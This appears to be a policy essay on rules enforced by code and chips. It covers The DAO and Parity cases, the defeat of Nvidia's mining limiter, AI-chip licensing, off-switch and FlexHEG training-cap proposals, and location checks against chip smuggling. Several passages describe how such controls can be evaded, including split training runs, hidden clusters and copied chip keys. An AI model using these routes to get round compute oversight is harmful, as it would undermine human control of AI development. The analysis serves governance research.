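On 17 June 2016 someone began draining the fund. The program had a "split" function for moving an investor's ether into a new, smaller fund, and the attacker made it call itself again before the first call had finished, collecting ether many times in a single transaction. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin (2016), explained the flaw in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* during the attack. The attacker took about $60 million, according to Grimmelmann. It is debatable whether this was theft, because the investors had agreed that the code would define their rights, and the code had allowed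 every payment.

The attacker could not withdraw the ether from the new fund for about 27 days, which left time to debate a response. Buterin's post described a proposed software change that would freeze the ether without reversing any transaction. By mid-July the proposal had become a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that would take the ether back. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, did not want to appear to be deciding the matter. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that the decision could not be made by the foundation "or any other single entity", and turned to the community.

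The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that an "irregular state change" had moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. This was more than the attacker had taken because it included ether that volunteers had moved out of The DAO for safekeeping. About 85% of miners, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, adopted the change.

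A minority of the network kept the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attack was never reversed. In their declaration of independence, they described their blockchain as "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would concentrate its resources on the new ledger, citing community consensus as measured partly by an informal vote of ether holders. An opinion piece in Bitcoin Magazine objected that Buterin had earlier called that vote a way to see "which way the wind is blowing". The writer complained that the system depended on the foundation's good faith, but did not accuse the foundation of acting in bad faith.

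### The Parity freeze

Parity Technologies made Ethereum wallets that needed several owners' signatures to release a payment. After a major theft, it issued new code on 20 July 2017. Every wallet created from that code relied on one shared program, which Parity had left without an owner, so anyone could claim and delete it.

On 6 November a user called devops199 did that, apparently by accident. The wallets still held their ether but could no longer send it. Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, according to the security company Sophos. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* valued the ether at $162 million. In early August, the law firm Proskauer recounts, a user had recommended the step that would have prevented the accident. Parity considered this an optional improvement and left it for a later update.

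Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher quoted in Fortune (2017), thought only another hard fork could reactivate the program. EIP-999, a formal proposal to restore a corrected version, followed in April 2018. It lost even though the owners of the frozen ether could use it to vote. Bitcoinist reported 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 indifferent. Ethereum never adopted the change.

"Ethereum is as immutable as you design it to be," one opponent wrote in the online discussion of *EIP-999*, and Parity had designed its wallets to depend on a program that someone could delete. Another asked whether a person who locked himself out of his wallet by mistake would also be entitled to a refund. A third suggested that people who wanted reversible transactions should choose programs that offered them and leave the underlying ledger alone.

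### Who had the last word

It is hard to find a principle that justifies rescuing The DAO's investors but not Parity's customers. The sums were similar in dollars; Grimmelmann puts the amount at stake in The DAO at more than $150 million. If anything, Parity's customers had the simpler claim, because nobody else was asking for their ether, whereas The DAO's attacker could cite the fund's terms to support a claim.

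Politics probably explains more. The first fork moved about 23 times as much ether as Parity's customers had lost, so a much larger share of the network had a stake in the outcome. There was also a deadline and an obvious wrongdoer. By 2018, people had seen a fork split the network, and many feared that a second rescue would make rescues routine.

In both cases, the final decision lay with the people who chose which software to run, including developers, miners, exchanges and ordinary users, rather than with the parties to the contract. Parity's customers could not unfreeze their own money, even though no one disputed that it was theirs. Like the third party in Schelling's house sale, the people choosing the software could release someone from a commitment, but a large group is harder to bribe or petition than one person.

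Both rules had an override, but nobody had settled who could use it or on what grounds. One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion thought that meetings of the core developers decided what counted as Ethereum. Another pointed out that the process had no way to measure what the community wanted. Ordinary courts may be slow, but litigants know where to take a dispute and can usually appeal. Grimmelmann concludes that blockchains cannot escape politics because they are made up of people.

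### What rigid terms cost

Legal scholars would still doubt that most businesses want inflexible contracts even if the code in these two cases had been perfect. Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* explains that anyone drafting a contract can either spend money beforehand on precise terms or use a vague standard and risk paying a court to interpret it later. If the future is uncertain, the vague standard is often cheaper. A company hiring a sales agent, for example, can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts", a phrase a program cannot execute.

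In Sklaroff's other example, a supplier ships poor goods and wants to make amends by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. With an ordinary contract, the two can settle this in a phone call. With a smart contract, they can do it only if they wrote that option into the program at the start. Otherwise they need a new contract, even though they agree on the change, and negotiating one raises awkward questions, such as what happens after the next bad shipment.

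Two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3, seem to have understood this and used an ordinary contract. Ripple gave R3 an option to buy 5 billion units of its currency, XRP, at $0.0085 each, and R3 agreed to help with Ripple's product and to negotiate a longer-term partnership. When the price reached $0.20, R3 could have paid $42.5 million for currency worth $1 billion, and the companies sued each other over whether R3 had done its part. A program could have delivered the XRP instantly, but Sklaroff argues that it could not have determined whether R3 had negotiated in good faith. Ripple would have been unwise to agree to automatic delivery without a way to check this.

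Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, looks at what people do with contracts besides enforcing them. Some include terms they know no court would uphold, such as a penalty for infidelity in a prenuptial agreement, to make their expectations clear. Others keep terms vague to protect a relationship. Levy cites a 1963 study by Stewart Macaulay, in which businessmen left many details of their deals unplanned because insisting on them would have suggested distrust. People also choose not to enforce terms they could, and use the possibility of a lawsuit as leverage in private negotiations.

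Levy grants that automatic enforcement could help people who can't afford to go to court, but it can also hurt debtors who rely on enforcement being slow and expensive. In her example, which is close to Szabo's car, subprime lenders have fitted devices that let them disable a borrower's vehicle remotely as soon as a payment is late. A lender that has to send someone to collect the car may wait a week, and by then the borrower may have been paid.

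### Code can be ambiguous too

Grimmelmann argues that even the meaning of code is not fixed. In version 2.7 of the Python programming language, the expression 3/2 gives 1, because that version drops the remainder. In version 3.7 it gives 1.5. Neither answer is wrong, so a reader has to know which version the programmer meant. The meaning of the expression therefore depends on what a community of programmers has agreed to call Python.

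The DAO's terms had the same weakness. They referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", a phrase that became ambiguous once there were two Ethereum blockchains. Words in ordinary languages tend to change meaning slowly, but Grimmelmann argues that blockchain languages have "occasional earthquakes", because a software upgrade can change what every existing contract does.

Facts outside the ledger are a further difficulty. A program that pays for a car on delivery needs a person or a data feed, called an oracle, to report the delivery. In a famous American case, a buyer and seller of 100,000 pounds of chicken disagreed over whether "chicken" meant young birds fit for frying or any chicken. Under a smart contract, the oracle would have had to decide this instead of a judge.

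Klass notes that scholars disagree about whether a smart contract amounts to a promise in law, and whether its code is comparable to a written agreement.

### The defenders' repairs

In *Smart Contracts*, Bushansky still sees great promise in these contracts for digital commerce. Most of the failures above have a technical remedy, but each remedy gives some discretion back to people.

The most direct remedy is to make the program upgradeable. OpenZeppelin, which develops standard smart contract components, argued after the Parity freeze that an upgrade mechanism could have moved the wallets to a safe version of their shared program. It was promoting its own platform at the time, but the point is sound. However, someone who can replace a faulty program can also replace a good one with a program that pays him. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* distinguishes strong smart contracts, which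 are prohibitively expensive to change, from weak ones, which are not. An upgradeable contract may look strong to everyone else, but it is weak for whoever holds the upgrade key.

Requiring several key holders makes that power harder to abuse. Suppose an upgrade needs three signatures out of five, and each holder has a 10% chance of approving an improper one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve is 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single holder. The improvement largely disappears if all five work for the same company and take instructions from the same manager. Honest holders must still decide what counts as improper, so they act as a small committee with veto power. The signature requirement also protects only the actions it covers. Parity's wallets had this feature, but a stranger was still able to delete the program they relied on.

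A time delay lets people inspect a payment or an upgrade before it takes effect. The DAO's 27-day waiting period showed how useful a delay can be, though its designers had not intended it as a defence against theft. A delay is of little use unless somebody has the power to intervene before it ends, so designers have to decide who holds that power. A delay also holds up urgent repairs unless they add an emergency procedure that skips it.

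Formal verification, which Buterin encouraged after the attack, uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. Trying to prove that no investor could withdraw more than his share would have exposed The DAO's flaw before anyone put money in. But Grimmelmann points out that no proof can show that the specification matches what people want from the program. People have to judge that themselves, and they can overlook something. Parity's engineers, for example, might have proved that every payment needed enough signatures without asking who could delete the shared program.

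The parties can also sign an ordinary contract that sets out what should happen if the code goes wrong. Sklaroff describes how companies that used electronic data interchange, an earlier system for exchanging orders and invoices by computer, often signed conventional agreements to govern it. The DAO's founders instead wrote legal terms that gave the code priority. A conventional agreement would have given the investors a better legal claim against the attacker, though they would still have had to find him.

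Anyone designing an automatic rule for an AI developer should therefore decide in advance who can suspend or change it, on what grounds and how quickly. Otherwise, that power will go to whoever controls the software when something breaks, which may well be the developer.

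## Limits built into chips: Nvidia's mining limiter and the proposals to cap AI training

In February 2021 the chip company Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card designed for video games. Such cards were also good at the repetitive calculation with which Ethereum's miners then earned ether. Miners were buying them in bulk, and gamers could hardly find one. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver (the software through which a computer controls it) would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

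Researchers have since proposed limits for the chips that train AI. The mining limiter is useful evidence about how well such limits might work, because Nvidia shipped it and many people could make money by defeating it.

### How long the mining limiter held

On the day of the announcement, Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, thought there was a real chance that the limit would not last long, since similar software locks had a poor record and miners had a strong motive to break them. Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold, and their owners could keep the old drivers.

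Within three weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia released a developer driver that lacked part of the mining limit, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The company said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked, and the driver did not run on Linux, the system that large mining operations preferred.

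Nvidia could repair the damage only on new cards. It made RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 reject the older drivers (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*). The same month, it extended the limit to newly made cards of three more powerful models, as Wuebbling announced for the company in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

The repaired limit held fully for about three months and partly for about a year. In August 2021 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a way to reach 70% of a card's full mining speed. In May 2022 it said it could remove the limit entirely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that only two limited models remained locked. Tom's Hardware's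 *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* describes how those two soon reached 90% of full speed.

Nvidia had already undone the limit once by accident, and in October 2022 it removed it deliberately, without mentioning the change in the driver's release notes. Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted the removal as an attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* found that explanation implausible because mining was no longer profitable.

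Financial incentives explain much of the outcome. In the deterrence model from the first section, the gain from a breach was large, the cost of an attack was small and the expected penalty was close to zero. In March 2021 Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter earned a profit of around $5 a day. At half speed a card could earn at most half as much, so removing the limit from 10,000 cards was worth at least $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. Because one workaround served every card of the same model, the cost per card was tiny. Mining was also legal in most countries, so miners had little reason to fear a penalty.

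Still, Nvidia's limiter kept most miners from running the newest cards at full speed for roughly a year. A year's delay might be very useful to a government trying to slow a dangerous AI project, but a limit that lasts only a year would not work well as a permanent rule.

### A licence that runs out

The mining limiter had to detect what a card was calculating, which is hard to do reliably. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, avoids this problem by using offline licensing, an idea from earlier work by Aarne, Kulp and others. The chip stops unless a regulator has authorised further use, regardless of what it is calculating. Petrie thinks this is probably simpler to build than the mining limiter.

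A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a secret cryptographic key. When the chip starts up, it checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the serial number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

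The chip never has to connect to the internet, because its owner can collect the identity numbers of a thousand chips and request licences by email. Letting licences expire is also more reliable than sending an "off" command, which an owner could block.

Petrie estimated that manufacturers could deliver such a system within a year by updating firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, then its leading AI chip, already had the necessary protections. The chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and a counter stops the owner from going back to an older version. Those protections would not have blocked the faulty driver Nvidia released in March 2021, because it was new and properly signed. Petrie acknowledged that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never install the fix.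 Withholding licences would not help if the flaw let a chip run without a licence.

Someone with the chip in a laboratory could also attack it physically, though repeating this on thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set a similarly modest goal for firmware locks, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They do not expect perfect security and would keep export controls.

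Offline licensing is a blunt way to oversee a developer that operates openly. A clock-cycle licence determines whether a chip runs but not what it does, so a licensed company can train whatever it likes. To punish a breach, a regulator would have to stop all the company's chips, including those serving hospitals or schools. Such a heavy penalty is hard to use, so a developer might reasonably bet that the regulator would keep renewing its licences.

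### Ten thousand small locks

A firmware lock relies on a few security components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip instead. Each block would perform a small but essential function, such as routing data left or right, and would stop when its allowance ran out. The allowance would start at zero every time the chip was switched on. To raise it, the block would produce a random number and the regulator would sign a licence for that number, so an old licence would not work.

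The blocks would take up little room. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, which makes 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 is a tight budget once engineers add defences against physical attack, judging by experience with smartcards. But even if each block had to be five times as large, they would together use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

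With so many blocks, an attacker has to succeed against every one, whereas attackers in computer security usually need only one success. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of safely disabling any given block, and the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

However, the attempts might not be independent. An error in the shared design would affect every block, just as one workaround affected every mining card. Someone who stole the regulator's key could also license all the blocks. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

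### Capping a training run, step by step

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would examine a chip's work as well as switch the chip on and off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" sealed in a protective enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would have access to all the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likens it to a supervisor watching every instruction. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

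If a regulator capped each training run at 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in about 29 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

The factory would install the initial rules in the guarantee processor's firmware. These rules would set the training cap and define what counts as a single run, because a developer could otherwise present one large run as several small ones.

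Adding up each chip's operations is hard because chips in a cluster constantly exchange results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000 operations.

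They solve this by having every guarantee processor keep a separate figure for each chip that could have influenced its data. These figures travel with the data. A receiving processor copies any entries it lacks and, where both lists have a figure for the same chip, keeps the higher one. Chip A would then hold "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which gives the right total. The list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

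The guarantee processor would block any operation that would exceed the cap. But a developer could also evade the cap by stopping just short of it, saving the half-trained model, and loading it into a supposedly new run as ordinary data. To counter this, an auditor could vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or the system could delay such data for three months. With the delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten consecutive runs, and the delays between them would add more than two years.

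The processor could require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. A developer that had passed an audit might receive a temporary licence to exceed the cap. When permission ran out, the chip could revert to baseline rules that still allowed harmless work, such as running an approved model or computing on a small cluster.

A change to the cap or its rules would take effect only if enough of the authorised parties signed it. With five authorised parties, for example, the design might require four signatures to rewrite the rules but only three to move the cap within a range fixed in advance. The parties could then correct a badly chosen cap without letting the developer set its own.

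But the signatories could also vote to change who approves later updates. In David Dalrymple's original version of FlexHEG, the rules would have permanently restricted future rules, for example by forbidding any requirement that chips report to a government. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Nobody knows how to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise every update that adds one.

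A developer could use the same device without any regulator. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which a chip owner accepts a rule for a fixed period, cannot revoke it, and can prove this to others. This is close to Schelling's voluntary sacrifice of freedom. If such chips had existed in 2023, Anthropic could have used them to back its promise to pause with a limit on computing power, though it could still have rented other chips.

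FlexHEG also cannot detect a user's intentions. The computation that finds a flaw in a hospital's software looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by purpose and readiness. Seven monitor the use of computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

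| Rating | What the rating means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud providers' records, measurement of a site's power use, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
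| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, networking limits built into chips |

The first two rows would be enough for much domestic regulation. A government can require a cloud company to report who is renting 50,000 chips. A treaty between rivals requires more. Ansari names six mechanisms as its technical core: on-chip counting, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain. The first four still need research and development, so the mechanisms that treaties most need are mostly the least mature, though inspection is an important exception.

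The H100 already has counters that track its operations, and Ansari suggests using these for domestic rules while engineers develop something stronger. The counters are the cheapest option, but their readings are the easiest to falsify because Nvidia built them to find faults, not to prevent tampering by a dishonest owner.

Ansari uses an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. A project that began when the paper appeared would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari estimates that the small group of companies that make advanced chips could lose its dominance as early as 2032 or as late as 2036, after which governments would find it much harder to insist on a device in every chip. If that happened in 2032, only a nearly flawless project would finish in time.

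Petrie and Aarne reached a similar figure by a different method. They allowed 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But they wanted FlexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished their biggest data centres, so they favoured parts that a data centre can add to existing machines, such as a replacement for the card that connects each chip to the network.

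These numbers are rough. Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and a chip company or intelligence agency may have made more progress in secret. But Ansari reported that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch, let alone tested them against physical attack. Ansari advises governments to pay for the research now and not to pass laws that assume the devices exist.

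### Chips that are already out there

A cap built into new chips does not restrict old ones, as Nvidia found with its earlier graphics cards. For existing AI chips, Petrie proposes a firmware update that governments would require by law or make a condition of future purchases. A company that wants next year's chips would have a strong reason to comply, but somebody with a hidden warehouse of chips would not.

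*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that most of their measures concern chips already under control, while far fewer deal with finding the rest. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a government could do better.

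Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A hidden cluster near the size that satellites might miss could therefore break the cap in under a year.

This is a serious problem for a treaty but a smaller one for a government overseeing a known company. A leading developer would struggle to hide a large data centre because of its staff, investors and electricity bills. The developer's old chips would also become uncompetitive within about four years.

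### A moving target

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency tripled every year, the illustrative rate used earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1/420 as many after five and a half years, the shortest development and deployment time Ansari estimates. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a finished model spend more computing on each answer. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically uses less than 1% of the computing that went into the original.

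FlexHEG answers that the signatories can lower the cap. This works for a while, but each reduction applies the cap to more universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors have to find smaller hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement fails first at detecting such facilities. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the most computing-intensive AI. A cap could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps by several years, but could not prevent it indefinitely.

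Developers may also stop needing large data centres. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers synchronised their work only every 38 minutes. Training this way weakens any rule that works by slowing the connections between chips.

FlexHEG works better here because its count of operations follows the data. Chips in Texas and Norway would add their operations to the same list if both had guarantee processors. A developer might still train several models separately and combine them into a larger system, and the processors could not easily detect this. Petrie and colleagues think the combined system would be less capable than one trained as a whole, and they would set the cap lower to allow for it. They also suggest requiring developers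 to report what each model is for.

### Who holds the keys

Putting the rules in one guarantee processor makes them easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. This protects against one faulty processor, but not against a faulty instruction with valid signatures. If every chip had to install an update within three months, one bad update could halt much of the world's AI computing, just as deleting one shared program froze 587 Parity wallets. Trying each update on a small number of chips first would reduce the risk.

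The keys need similar care. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed them could leave every chip permanently disabled. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to sign each licence together. Licences that last for days would also keep chips running through a network failure.

Abuse by the legitimate keyholders is harder to prevent. A government could use the licences to shut down a critic, a foreign competitor or an entire country's AI industry. The US Department of War objected to depending on Anthropic, and a foreign government has more reason to object to an American off-switch in every chip it buys. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot solve.

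Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any change, and they prefer rules that apply to everyone over licences that an official can refuse to one company. The baseline rules would protect some uses of a chip from any later decision, like a bill of rights. However, because owners could not be made to update these rules, nobody could reliably fix a mistake in them. The governments in charge might also never agree to such limits on themselves, and any state able to make advanced chips could leave the arrangement by making them without the device.

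The safest way to address the fear of abuse is to leave out the off-switch. Governments could limit FlexHEG to verification, so that it would prove how a developer had used its chips but could not shut them down. Such a device would give the keyholders no new power to coerce anyone. But a developer could then exceed the cap, and a regulator or court would have to act on the proof.

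## Finding exported chips: licence terms and location checks

A chip can help an outsider check where it is even if it has no off-switch. The US government wants this because its export laws restrict where the most advanced AI chips may go, and smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China anyway. Location also matters for overseeing AI developers, since an inspector can't count the chips in a data centre they don't know about.

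### What a buyer owes after the sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the export controls on chips. Since 2022 a seller has generally needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The application names the buyer and the intended use, and the buyer may have to sign a statement confirming both.

These duties still apply after a chip has been exported. A Malaysian company that lawfully buys a server containing restricted chips may not re-export it to China without permission, and may need permission even to transfer it to another user in Malaysia. A deliberate breach can lead to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction.

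On paper, the fine alone should deter most smugglers. Suppose a smuggler makes a 30% profit on a shipment worth V. In the deterrence model from the first section, the fine removes the incentive if

0.3V ≤ p × 2V,

so a 15% chance of paying it would be enough. But a shell company with a rented office and an empty bank account can't pay 2V, and the people behind it may live in a country that won't hand them over.

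Catching smugglers is also difficult. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave Tavenner two reasons in *Should We Track AI Chips?* American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where US police can't easily intervene. And a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, which gives smugglers several chances to divert it. The original seller may have a contract only with the first of these firms.

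BIS looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These methods catch some smugglers, but Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

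Exceptions to the licence requirement can create further gaps. Under a January 2025 rule, which rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes, companies in many countries could each buy up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without an ordinary licence, so ten shell companies could have collected 17,000. The same rule required buyers seeking one kind of bulk authorisation to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the right country, and listed timed signals as a possible method. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but the idea of requiring a technical check to buy chips has survived.

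### How many chips go missing

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, but the total would be twice that minimum if the known schemes were half of all smuggling, and ten times if they were a tenth.

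Trade statistics provide a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the larger estimate. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Malaysia is only one route. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also traced purchases by universities.

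The case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, shows how large a single smuggling scheme can be. According to the US Justice Department, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and received more than $50 million from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a similar pattern of shell companies and false paperwork across four federal cases.

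On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Hsu case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term but do not slow China's efforts to replace American chips. A location check can show that an H200 is in Shanghai, but whether its presence there is a crime depends on a policy that a president can change quickly.

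### Timing a chip's reply

Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on the time a signal takes to travel, a method CSET calls ping-based location verification.

1. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a long random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
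3. The server checks that the signature came from that particular chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2

kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. The southern tip of China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a landmark server in Singapore that gets a reply in 10 milliseconds can rule out China altogether. A chip in China would need about 20 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight cable.

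The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because the signal needs a minimum time to cover the distance. A smuggler could put a relay computer next to the landmark server in Singapore, but the relay would still have to forward the random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature. The chip could not sign the number in advance because the number is not available until the server sends it.

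A careful regulator would allow for links faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that a chip is within about 1,500 km, which would still exclude China in the Singapore example. Excluding China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds over fibre, or 0.9 milliseconds to allow for radio. Ordinary internet connections take detours and pass through equipment that adds delay, so chips that are where they should be might fail this test unless the landmark server had a very good connection to them.

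A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. It means only that the owner has not shown the chip to be in the permitted area, and a busy network could be the reason. APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) describes a pilot of a similar method, in which three computers surrounding a web server measured delays to it. In about 200 experiments, the method never accepted a false location but rejected 2.4% of true ones. With so few trials, the actual rate of false acceptances could easily have been 1% or more.

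Suppose a system for chips had the same error rates and checked 100,000 chips, of which smugglers had diverted 1,000. It would flag all 1,000, but also 2.4% of the other 99,000, or 2,376 chips that had not been diverted. Only about 30% of the flagged chips would be in the wrong place. Checking again at another time of day would help a lot if the errors came from temporary network congestion. If the errors were independent, only 57 of the chips that had not been diverted would fail both checks. But chips in a data centre with a bad connection would keep failing.

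The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper supporting the bill, assumes that each chip has a unique key that nobody can extract. Anyone who copied the key could load it onto a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge promptly while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. GeoComply sells location-checking technology and has an interest in the bill passing, but the assumption is standard in this field. Copying one chip's key should not help with copying another's, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each chip unless the shared design had a flaw.

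Satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fake, because an owner can broadcast false satellite signals inside their own building. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* was an early proposal to use delays despite their lower precision, because they are harder to fake.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public study of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They assessed inventory software, several kinds of geolocation, and inspections in person, by video and by post (where the owner sends in chips for checking). They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

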